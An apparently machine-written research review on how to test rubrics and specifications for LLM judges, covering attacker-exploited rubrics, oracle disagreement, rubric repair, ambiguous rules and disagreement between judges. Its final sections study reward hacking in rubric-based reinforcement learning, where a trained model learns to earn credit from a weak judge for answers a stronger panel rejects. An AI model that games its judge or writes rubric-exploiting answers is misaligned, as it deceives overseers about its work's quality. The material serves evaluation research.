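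Over 150 tasks, the share of rubrics the attacker exploited ranged from 8 percent with Opus 5 as the generator to 26 percent with GPT-5.4-mini. For three older Claude generators, the rate depended heavily on the type of task. It was 52 to 60 percent when the evidence was too thin for a firm answer and zero when the question had a false premise. Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard tasks because at least two of three reference generators had failed on them. On these tasks, the eleven generators' rates ranged from 36 to 98 percent.

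A rate from one rubric per task can be misleading. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacker exploited some rubrics but not others. Evaluators should therefore test the specific rubric they intend to use rather than rely on its generator's average.

A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5. Only the fall for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the three comparisons.

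### How much of the zero follows by construction

Qin and colleagues also tested two fixed rubrics on the hard tasks. The first was each task's certificate rewritten as a rubric, with an automatic zero for any unsupported claim. The attacker exploited it on 0 of 45 tasks. The second, the crude rubric, asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalized hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64 percent of the tasks, and seven of the eleven generators did no better.

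Much of the contrast follows from the design, so it doesn't prove that a good specification solves the problem. If the judge and the oracle both apply the certificate perfectly, any answer that violates it scores zero and the honest answer scores more, so no attack can succeed. This would hold even if the certificate were wrong about what honesty requires. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not an independent validation, because the judge and the oracle share the certificate.

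With the certificate as its rubric, Haiku never scored an answer that Opus considered a violation as high as the honest one. So Haiku can probably apply a suitable rubric to these tasks, which makes it harder to blame the judge for the failures under other rubrics. But finding no exploits in only 45 tasks is still compatible with a true exploit rate of up to about 6 percent.

Haiku may also have had few dishonest answers to catch under the certificate rubric, because the attacker wrote new answers for each rubric and an honest answer scores best under that one. In 2,100 recorded attacks across the benchmark, the oracle found 522 violations, and 514 of them scored at least as high as the honest answer. Nearly every dishonest answer succeeded, so the exploit rate depends mainly on how often a rubric leads the attacker to write one.

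A true specification swap would rescore the successful attacks under the certificate rubric. The closest experiment had no attacker. For each of 18 hard tasks, Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing a rubric, and Haiku scored them under both a rubric written by Opus 4.8 and the certificate rubric. Thirteen tasks had at least one honest answer, and in all 13 an honest answer scored highest under both rubrics. The generated rubrics were adequate for choosing among ordinary answers, at least in this small sample, although many of them failed against an attacker.

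The comparison would be less circular if an expert wrote the repaired rubric from the question and documents without seeing the certificate. Any exploits would then be places where the expert's rubric and the certificate differ, and someone would have to decide which was right.

### The same attacks under three oracles

The oracle mattered more than the judge or the attacker in Qin and colleagues' checks. Replacing Haiku with Sonnet or Opus as judge changed which answer scored higher in 4 of 60 stored cases and changed no exploit verdict, though only 10 of the cases contained a violation. Replacing the attacker with GPT-5.5 reduced the number of exploits of Opus 5's rubrics from 16 to 15 out of 45.

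They then froze those 45 rubrics, GPT-5.5's attacks, the certificates and Haiku's scores, and changed only the oracle:

| Oracle | Rubrics exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 66.7% |

The other two oracles also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged. A majority vote would give 28 exploits, but no person labelled the disputed answers, so nobody knows which count is closest to the truth. In an earlier check, one of the benchmark's authors agreed with the Opus oracle on 38 of 40 answers, but that shows little about these attacks because they weren't among the answers checked.

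An oracle that applies a certificate is also a judge that applies a specification, and it can go wrong in the same ways. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three of the supposedly honest reference answers, and an audit found that all three conflicted with their written certificates. One lacked a required caution about a small study. Some of the oracles' explanations relied on an answer's overall honesty, and others on particular unmet requirements. This resembles the difference between purposive and literal judging, but the explanations don't establish why the rates differ.

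The largest gap between oracles is 42 points, which is more than the 28-point gap between Opus 5's rubrics and the crude rubric when both are measured with the Opus oracle. An evaluator should therefore never compare specifications that were checked by different oracles. Even when the same oracle checks both, it is worth repeating the comparison with another, in case the first is more lenient towards the kind of answer that one of the specifications encourages.

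### Content, format, aggregation and model

If a judge seems too strict, the cause could be what the specification says, how it sets out the criteria, how a formula combines the verdicts, or the judge model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) varied these separately. They invented twelve cloud-computing systems with known security problems and had judges grade reports on them. In the main experiment, 24 reports were correct and 48 each contained one planted flaw. A report normally had to satisfy every criterion to pass.

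| What varied | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| Content: hand-written or model-written criteria | 95.8% or 4.2% |
| Format of hand-written criteria: checklist, paragraph or 1–5 scores | 95.8%, 97.9% or 95.8% |
| Format of model-written criteria: same three formats | 4.2%, 4.2% or 8.3% |
| Three judges with the hand-written checklist | 95.8% to 100% |
| Three judges with the model-written checklist | 0% to 4.2% |
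| Aggregation: every criterion required, or one failure allowed | 5.6% or 69.4% |

The last row comes from a larger set of 108 reports and another model-written rubric.

With the usual judge, both the hand-written and model-written checklists caught all 48 flawed reports, so testing only flawed reports would have shown no difference between them. But the model-written checklists also failed correct reports, because they included requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on how to fix a problem.

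When a report must meet every criterion to pass, small errors add up, even if no single criterion looks bad on inspection. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5 percent of correct reports, and do so independently, only about 60 percent of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) will pass.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that evaluators should check the rubric first and the judge last. Their evidence for leaving the judge until last is narrower, because all three judges were Claude models reading short reports with simple criteria. Pan and colleagues found a 25-point difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the same checklists. The Claude judges also diverged when they had more room for interpretation. When they were given only general scales for qualities such as completeness, and a report needed the top score on each to pass, Haiku passed 12.5 percent of the correct reports and Opus passed 79.2 percent.

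The format of the criteria also mattered on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked whether model responses were faithful to their sources. Using ten model-written criteria, the judge passed 41.2 percent of the faithful responses when the criteria were a checklist and 75.0 percent when they were one paragraph. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to aggregation, since a judge that reads the paragraph as a whole can overlook one borderline inference in an otherwise faithful response.

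In this experiment, knowing the intended standard seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric. The person who wrote the criteria by hand knew which flaws the reports would contain. In twelve further reports that omitted a real problem outside the planned scenario, the hand-written rubric caught none of the omissions. A model could also learn the intended standard from examples. After it had seen 36 reports labelled pass or fail, its revised rubric passed more than 80 percent of correct reports instead of 5.6 percent, and 75 percent on the systems for which it had seen no labels.

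Accuracy can hide the harm from an overly strict rubric. Before that revision, the rubric caught 98.6 percent of flawed reports but passed only 5.6 percent of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89 percent on a test set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed, and 52 percent on a balanced one. Evaluators who collect false accepts tend to have test sets of mostly flawed reports, so separate error rates for flawed and correct reports are especially important for them.

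To find which criterion causes the trouble, Asgari and colleagues divide each rejection equally among the criteria that the answer failed. If an answer failed k criteria, each gets

φ = 1/k

This is the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. If someone adds the criteria to the rubric in random order, the first failed criterion added causes the rejection, and each of the k failed criteria is equally likely to be first. A criterion gets credit for its share in rejecting a bad answer and blame for its share in rejecting a good one.

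Suppose a bad reply at the shop fails the criteria on the return period and the receipt. Each criterion gets half a point of credit. If a good reply fails only a criterion that demands the policy's exact words, that criterion gets a full point of blame. The shop can delete it without letting any bad reply in the sample pass, as long as none of them failed only that criterion. A criterion with no credit may still be necessary if the sample has no example of the fault it is meant to catch.

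### Repairing a rubric by comparing solutions

A specification's author may not think of a requirement until two solutions handle it differently. RubricCraft uses such differences to repair rubrics. In an example from Hasanbeig and colleagues, a user wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. One solution uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, which will be wrong once someone changes the values being added. If the rubric checks only the numbers, both get full marks.

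The system has several models attempt a task and a judge grade each attempt on every criterion. It then looks for four defects: differences between attempts that no criterion covers, criteria that good attempts fail, criteria on which every attempt gets the same verdict, and criteria that the judge can't decide from the evidence. A model rewrites the rubric, and the judge grades the attempts again.

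Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the results by swapping the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same 242 spreadsheets, which GPT-6 Astra had produced, under four rubrics per task, three times each. The researchers counted a spreadsheet as wrong if less than 80 percent of the cells to be changed matched the benchmark's reference solution. By that standard, 105 spreadsheets were wrong.

| Rubric | Wrong spreadsheets passed |
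|---|---|
| Written from the task and source file | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7% |
| Repaired using one model's attempts | 32.1% |
| Repaired using three models' attempts | 40.6% |

None of the rubrics failed any of the 61 spreadsheets that the benchmark accepted, so the lower rates did not come from rejecting everything. But most of the improvement was already present in the first draft, and repairing it with one model's attempts made almost no difference. The draft's generator had more detailed instructions than the simple rubric's author and, unlike that author, could see how the reference solution differed from the source file. As in Asgari and colleagues' experiment, the better text came from a writer who knew more about the right answer.

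Repairing the rubrics using three models' attempts seems to have made them worse, although the reference solutions are partly responsible. Other models audited 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that appeared in all three attempts. The auditing models also judged the reference solution wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so some spreadsheets counted as wrong may have been right.

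That last problem limits any method based on differences. If every chatbot the shop tries omits receipts, comparing their answers won't reveal that the specification omits them too.

### Specifications that reject good answers

A specification swap can also test whether the specification demands too much. The evaluator loosens the suspect requirement and rescores the answers that failed. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) did this in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* with coding benchmarks, where a computer runs the tests, so misapplied criteria are not a concern.

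One Django task asked for a fix to a template filter that failed to join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which the program computes only when needed. The tests also required the software to add two lazy integers, so a programmer could fix the filter as described and still fail the tests.

Aggarwal and Hu used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check from each task's description and tests whether a reasonable, correct solution could fail. They flagged a task if both models answered yes. On 206 tasks with existing labels, this method flagged 89 percent of those known to have overly strict tests and 4 percent of those known to be sound. It also flagged 23 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software repositories. The Pro figure is less certain because they had no known-sound Pro tasks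 on which to measure false alarms.

Next, Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude to loosen the tests for 108 flagged Verified tasks. It did so for 93 and declined the other 15, saying their tests already matched the description. Of the 2,186 previously failed patches from all 108 tasks, 61 percent passed the loosened tests, counting those from the 15 unchanged tasks as still failing. A looser test lets more patches through whether or not the old one was too strict, so the 61 percent may include incorrect patches. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu told Claude to loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. It produced usable tests for 76, and 29 percent of the 417 failed patches from all 79 tasks then passed. When Aggarwal and Hu left the earlier findings out of the instructions and allowed Claude to leave the tests alone, it changed no tests for the control tasks, while 49 percent of the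 failed patches on flagged tasks passed.

Of the 120 patches that newly passed, 96 came from five control tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few from each task and found that, in four of the five, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, which means the loosened tests had become too weak.

Their safeguards could not prevent this. A loosened test had to fail the unrepaired software, pass the reference solution and keep passing the patches that had passed before. One loosened test met all three conditions but would have accepted any absolute file path that named the program pylint, including a wrong one. A looser specification needs to be tested on answers known to be bad, just as a stricter one needs to be tested on good answers.

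### Asking a model whether the text is complete

It would take much less work to ask a model to read the specification and report any faults. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to measure how well this works. They had models turn programming-contest problems into formal specifications, which are logical conditions that a computer can check. They then ran each specification on the contest's official tests and on inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. A faulty specification either accepted something the problem ruled out or rejected something the problem allowed.

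GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that compiled for 527 problems, and 191 of them failed at least one test. The same model then judged its own specifications, with the problem statement and a few of the tests in its prompt.

| Model's verdict | Passed every test | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 | 49 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 142 |
| Total | 336 | 191 |

The review helped, but 14 percent of the specifications the model approved still had a fault that a concrete test could expose, compared with 36 percent of all specifications before the review. The true share could be higher, since a finite set of tests can miss faults too. For the same reason, some of the 26 apparent false alarms may have been justified.

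An incomplete specification can look plausible. One of the faulty specifications was for a problem that asked for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, but it only required that the two numbers not both be even. It therefore accepted 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. A model that makes this mistake when writing the specification may well make it again when reviewing it. Newer models, or a reviewer other than the author, might do better. But the shop's task is harder in one respect, because a contest problem states all its requirements, while a model can't detect that the shop forgot receipts if nothing in its input mentions them.

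Letting a model rewrite a rubric can make the rubric worse. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus review their hand-written rubric for ambiguities and gaps and revise it over four rounds. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2 percent to 5.6 percent in one run and 11.1 percent in another, largely because Opus had added requirements for advice on repairs. When Opus reviewed the rubric learned from labelled reports, it removed a criterion on unmentioned weaknesses as vague. The share of unplanned omissions detected with that rubric then fell from 100 percent to 25.0 and 8.3 percent.

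In another experiment, a model's own test cases did not expose such faults. The model wrote reports that it thought should pass or fail, and the judge agreed with its verdicts on at least 71 of 72 in every round. The test cases missed that the rubric failed 94 percent of the correct reports, because the model had written them to the same mistaken standard.

Asgari and colleagues had more success when they checked each proposed edit against labelled reports and prevented the reviewer from changing criteria that came from people or labels. This kept nine of ten rubrics within 5 points of their original performance. In the tenth, the reviewer reworded a protected criterion so heavily that the system accepted it as a new one, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0 to 58.3 percent.

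## Finding cases that the specification does not decide

An evaluator has to find the cases that a specification leaves undecided before rewriting it to settle them. The obvious method is to have two judges apply the text and collect the answers on which they differ, but judges can also differ on cases that the text clearly decides. Suppose the shop's judges split on both "You have about a month", which the criterion leaves undecided, and "Returns are easy with us!", which it clearly rules out. Both records show one pass and one fail, so the shop can't tell from the split alone which kind of case it has found.

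A single judge's score doesn't show whether the judge had to choose between meanings that the specification left open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions understand these terms differently, so a judge has to settle on one meaning before it can return a score.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguishes the settled core of a rule from its uncertain edge, which he calls the penumbra. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Hart argued that the words of a rule cannot settle cases in the penumbra, so two people can disagree about such a case without either having made a mistake, which is impossible in the core. His critic Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have right answers, which judges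 can find in the principles behind the law. An evaluator doesn't have to resolve that dispute, because a case is undecided for practical purposes if competent readers of the specification can reasonably disagree about it.

### A search for the edge of a rule

Rhodes (2026), in *PENUMBRA*, describes a search for answers near this edge. The rules come from a constitution for an AI financial adviser, and one of them forbids the selective omission of material information. Two models judge each answer, using a written checklist for the rule. Their verdicts give three levels: pass if both accept the answer, violation if both reject it, and split if they disagree. For each rule and each of five ways of breaking it, the search runs as follows:

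1. It starts from a verified answer, one that both judges accept or both reject.
2. A model edits the answer by a few words. It softens a violation or hardens an answer at another level, but may not simply delete the defect, since that would cross the line trivially.
3. The two judges score the edited answer.
4. If the level is the same, the edited answer becomes the new starting point, and the allowance for the next edit grows, from words to a clause, a sentence and finally a paragraph.
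5. If the level has changed, the search stops and keeps the answers from before and after the last edit as a pair. If the two texts are too dissimilar, it discards the pair and continues.

In one pair, an adviser describes the risks of investing in a semiconductor company. The data it retrieved show that the company depends heavily on a few customers, a risk called customer concentration. One answer mentions only the high valuation and cyclical demand. The other adds three words, "customer concentration issues". Rhodes labels the shorter answer a violation and the longer one compliant. No keyword test could separate them, because the verdict depends on what the adviser knew and whether the missing fact was material. The shop's equivalent would be "You have 30 days" and "You have 30 days with a receipt", which also differ by three words.

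The search found 144 pairs, covering 47 of the 60 rules Rhodes selected. The median pair differed by 14 words, and in the median case the first edit was enough to change the level. When Rhodes instead had a model write a compliant answer and a violating one for the same scenario, the two typically differed by 378 words.

However, only 66 of the 144 pairs contain an answer on which the judges split, so an evaluator looking for undecided cases should start with those. In the other 78, the level went straight from pass to violation or the reverse, so the judges agreed about each answer. These pairs are useful for testing whether a judge notices a small but decisive change.

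### Why a judge's confidence was no guide

Asking one judge how sure it is would cost less, but it would not have let an evaluator pick out the borderline answers in Rhodes's test. The test used 77 compliant answers written at three levels of difficulty. The judge's mean confidence was 0.935 on the clear answers, 0.929 on heavily hedged ones and 0.928 on borderline ones, and 97 percent of its confidence ratings were 0.9 or higher.

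Disagreement between two judges rose with difficulty, from zero to 3.2 and then 9.1 percent, but the increase comes from only three of the 77 answers (0 of 24, 1 of 31 and 2 of 22). A revised set of checklists gave 1, 3 and 3 disagreements.

The design also limits what the increase can show. Rhodes wanted the borderline answers to be clearly compliant, but to look risky to a careless reader and defensible to a careful one. If an answer was as intended, a judge that rejected it made an error. The experiment provides some evidence that disagreement increases with difficulty, but a case can be difficult and still have a definite answer.

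Rhodes had planned a more direct test, with four rules that a simple check should be able to decide. If disagreement reflects open wording, judges should disagree less often under these rules. They disagreed on 4 of 143 answers (2.8 percent) under the four rules and on 80 of 1,531 (5.2 percent) under the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.14). All four disagreements under the simple rules came from one rule about scope, which probably didn't belong in that group.

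### Removing the checklist

A checklist can create disagreement that the rule alone would not. If the shop's rule is "Do not omit material information" and its checklist adds "The answer is complete", two judges may disagree about whether an answer is complete even though they agree on what is material.

To separate these sources, Rhodes had the same judges reassess the 66 pairs using only the obligation, without the checklist. This is a specification swap with two judges instead of one. Rhodes attributed a split to the obligation if the judges still disagreed, and to the checklist if they now agreed. One pair could not be classified. Of the remaining 65, the judges disagreed on 30 and agreed on 35, which would make the checklist responsible for 54 percent of the splits.

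But judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so Rhodes also had them reassess the same cases with the checklist still in place. They converged 37 percent of the time.

| Result of judging the 65 cases again | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the checklist | 35 | 54% |
| Agreement expected with the checklist kept | 24 | 37% |
| Difference | 11 | 17 points |

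About 24 of the 35 convergences would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the checklist's wording accounts for around 11. But if we treat the two rounds as independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error is also about 17 points, so the effect of the wording could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

The 30 persistent disagreements are harder to interpret than Rhodes's label, "penumbral", implies. Removing the checklist rules it out as the cause, but a judge that misunderstands the obligation will still misunderstand it without a checklist. New agreement doesn't prove that the obligation is clear either, since both judges may fall back on the same habit once the detailed criteria are gone. Someone still has to read the obligation and the answer to determine whether both verdicts are reasonable.

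The control is more useful for deciding where to look first. A fault in a checklist is usually easier to fix than one in the obligation behind it, and Rhodes's checklists were somewhat suspect because a model had rewritten 49 of the 60. A smaller trial used rules for a clinical assistant, with checklists made from templates. After the checklist was removed, the judges agreed on 11 of the 17 cases where they had split.

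Both judges in the search were Claude models, which may interpret the rules the same way and so agree on some cases that the rules do not decide. Rhodes wrote both constitutions for the study, and no human panel examined the pairs. A third Claude model, which had no part in the search, rejected 41 percent of the supposedly compliant answers in the 78 pass-or-violation pairs. Rhodes acknowledges that only human adjudicators can establish whether these answers lie at the edge of the rules.

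### Where human examiners divide

Unlike Penumbra, the Thai bar exam study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, includes a human panel. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions, with identical materials. Three essays, including the one that received 1, 7 and 8 points from the examiners, reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

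The grading regulation allows at most 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning. It doesn't specify which description fits an answer that explains the right principle but omits its section number.

The regulation is probably to blame for this split. If A were simply harsh or careless, the examiners should also have disagreed on the other two questions, but their agreement there was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, the same as that of three leading LLM judges. On the question with the missing section, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34, which is worse than chance. The omission was hard to overlook, since the three LLM judges mentioned it in all nine of their explanations. The graders saw the same omission but gave it different weight.

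An evaluator with only LLM judges could have missed the problem. The three leading judges gave the most disputed essay 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which makes the case look settled. None of the 26 judges averaged within A's range of 1 to 2 on the three essays. The study counts 22 as agreeing with the majority because they averaged at least 5, but only 16 averaged between 6 and 8, the range of the two examiners' scores. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the essays 5.5.

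Evaluators often choose as judge the model that agrees best with the average examiner. This would make the blind spot worse, because a model that reads the regulation as A does would score badly and be rejected. The finding rests on only three essays and one dissenting examiner, so we can't infer from it how often LLM judges miss a minority reading.

### Disagreement over a published model specification

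Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used disagreement to look for faults in OpenAI's model specification, the document that describes how its models should behave. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one request, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

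Twelve models answered each request. Another model rated, from 0 to 6, how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the standard deviation of these ratings measured the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues were therefore measuring differences between the models that write answers, which Rhodes was not.

They then had three evaluator models check answers from five OpenAI models against the specification, counting an "ambiguous" verdict as a failure. By majority vote, all five answers failed in 0.7 percent of the scenarios with low disagreement and 9.7 percent of those with high disagreement. They reasoned that if the specification permits any answer, five very different answers should include at least one acceptable one. When all five fail, the specification's principles may conflict. For example, a request for risky information might come from a legitimate researcher. Helping could violate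 the safety rules, while refusing could violate the instruction to assume good intentions.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that high-disagreement scenarios are harder. At least one answer failed in 82 percent of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, compared with 24 percent of randomly chosen scenarios. The result also depends heavily on the evaluators. If an objection from any one of them fails an answer, the 9.7 percent rises to 49.4 percent.

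The evaluators often disagreed: each pair gave the same verdict on only 68 to 77 percent of 5,000 answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. The evaluator o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the requirement of factual accuracy. The specification leaves open whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the evaluators' disagreements came from differences in interpretation like this one, and neither evaluator was consistently stricter.

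The method misses conflicts that every model resolves in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because under the specification models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Someone who gives priority to the specification's principles on factual accuracy could defend the refusal. The specification's writers should settle whether refusal is acceptable here, but the method did not flag the question because the models agreed.

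### Judges that split on a clear rule

To find out whether judges also disagree when the text is clear, an evaluator needs a rule whose correct result is known. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, called TradeoffBench. A judge compares two answers on five criteria. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge must return "underdetermined". The prompt explicitly rules out inventing weights or taking a majority vote. In the main test, it also includes the correct result for every criterion, so the judge only has to apply the rule.

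Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, handled all 2,855 clear wins and ties correctly, but they named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 conflicts. The rule explicitly covers these conflicts, so every named winner is a judge error. An evaluator who saw one model withhold a verdict and another name a winner might wrongly conclude that the rule was vague.

Many of the errors also followed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues repeated the test with the two answers in reverse order and found 577 instances in which a model chose the same answer both times. In all 577, the model chose the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote. Judges can therefore disagree about a clear rule, and they can also misread it in the same way.

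Reasoning removed almost all of these errors. In a similar test with reasoning enabled, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Real text was harder to judge. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared real answers whose strengths conflicted according to four human raters, it still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases under the explicit rule. In some of these cases, the model may have applied the rule correctly but judged the individual criteria differently from the raters.

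For one kind of undecided case, Pan and colleagues offer a test that needs no second judge. Suppose that a rubric lists criteria but doesn't fix their weights. If xₖ is the difference between answers A and B on criterion k, and wₖ is the weight, then A's lead is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The evaluator calculates A's smallest and largest possible leads over B under the permitted weights. If both are positive, A wins whatever the weights, and if both are negative, B wins. Otherwise the rubric does not determine a winner. In one example, A meets two criteria about travel options and costs, and B meets two about making a choice and being brief. Weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 give A a lead of 0.40, and reversing the weights gives B the same lead. This calculation reliably detects missing trade-offs between criteria, but it can't detect a vague word such as "material".

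A judge can give different verdicts on the same conversation under a rule whose wording hasn't changed. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six judges apply 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's specification, to 500 conversations. The judges usually found fewer violations of a rule when it appeared with the other 56 than when it appeared alone. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that an answer about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but not when given all 57.

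Liao and colleagues then changed the judge and the rules separately. Training one judge reduced the share of inconsistent results from 71 to 38 percent. Rewriting the rules for the same judge without training it also helped, particularly when the rewrite stated which rules take priority. Since both changes worked, they conclude that the inconsistency comes from the judge and the rules together.

### Trying both readings on purpose

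Instead of waiting for judges to diverge, an evaluator can instruct them to read the text in different ways. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote twelve instructions based on methods of legal interpretation. Two of them, narrow and broad, correspond to the literal and purposive views. They measure disagreement as entropy,

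H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of readers that return verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, twelve readers who all agree give 0, and a six-to-six split gives 1.

Five judge models applied 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution to test conversations, with no instruction on how to interpret the rules. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. Telling all the judges to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. This suggests that they had been interpreting the rules differently, although an instruction to read broadly could also produce agreement by pushing every judge towards the same verdict.

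The shop could have one judge assess "You have about a month" several times with an instruction to read the criterion narrowly and several times with an instruction to read it broadly. If the judge reliably fails the reply under the first instruction and passes it under the second, the criterion probably supports both readings. If it passes "Returns are easy with us!" under both, a judge error is more likely. A person should still review the cases where the verdict changes, because a model told to read narrowly may produce a reading that no sensible person would defend.

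### When a rewrite makes the judges agree

If judges disagree where a rubric's wording is open to interpretation, rewriting the disputed clauses should make them agree more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three developers. They split each rubric into clauses and had a model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other clauses in the same way.

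On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by 0.069 compared with the original rubric and by 0.074 compared with the control. Where the judges disagreed was therefore informative about the rubric's text. But their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, the rewrites did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

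The model that rewrote the clauses had never seen the experts' ratings, so it could choose a reading without knowing whether the experts shared it. The same could happen to the shop with "about a month". A rewrite saying that an approximate period counts would end the judges' disagreement, but the shop would still refuse a customer who comes back on day 31.

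## Separating the two causes during reinforcement learning

Suppose the shop adopts that rewrite and then trains its chatbot on the judge's scores. "About a month" now gets full marks, so training makes such replies more common. Over thousands of questions, training in effect searches for answers that score well. Some score well because they are better and others because the judge overrates them. Training reinforces both because it uses only the score.

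### How training differs from a prompted attacker

A prompted attacker is told to write bad answers that score well, and it is usually given the criteria. A model in training gets neither the instructions nor the criteria, but it makes far more attempts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, showing it only the questions. The model answered each of 12,519 medical questions 16 times on each of five passes, so the judge scored about a million answers in one run, compared with the 500 per criterion that Roy and colleagues' attacker wrote.

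An attacker can also succeed with a trick that works on a single question, whereas training favours habits that earn reward on many questions. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across rubrics. A model can meet that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content.

For the same reason, random errors by the judge do less harm than predictable ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, close to the 75.9 percent it reached with correct rewards. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker.

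An attacker deliberately gets bad answers past the judge, but a model in training usually improves in some respects while exploiting the judge in others, so a rising score reflects both. Mahmoud and colleagues try to separate the two effects with two comparisons. The first changes the judge and keeps the rubric, and the second keeps the judges and removes the rubric.

### The same answers under stronger judges

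They ran the training four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each of the two subjects. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and had it answer 300 test questions. The training judge and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored these answers using the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training.

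Their exploitation rate covers only the criteria that the model has just begun to satisfy in the training judge's view:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it at this checkpoint and failed it at the previous one. Suppose the shop compares its chatbot's replies to one question at two checkpoints:

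| Criterion | Weight | Judge, earlier | Judge, later | Panel members who accept the later reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the return period | 5 | Unmet | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Says that the customer needs a receipt | 3 | Unmet | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Is polite | 1 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Is shorter than 80 words | 1 | Met | Unmet | 0 of 3 |

Only the first two criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 8. The whole panel rejects the second, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Two panel members also reject the first, but it doesn't count as exploitation because the rejection must be unanimous. Because this rule is strict, Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds.

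| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With larger Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

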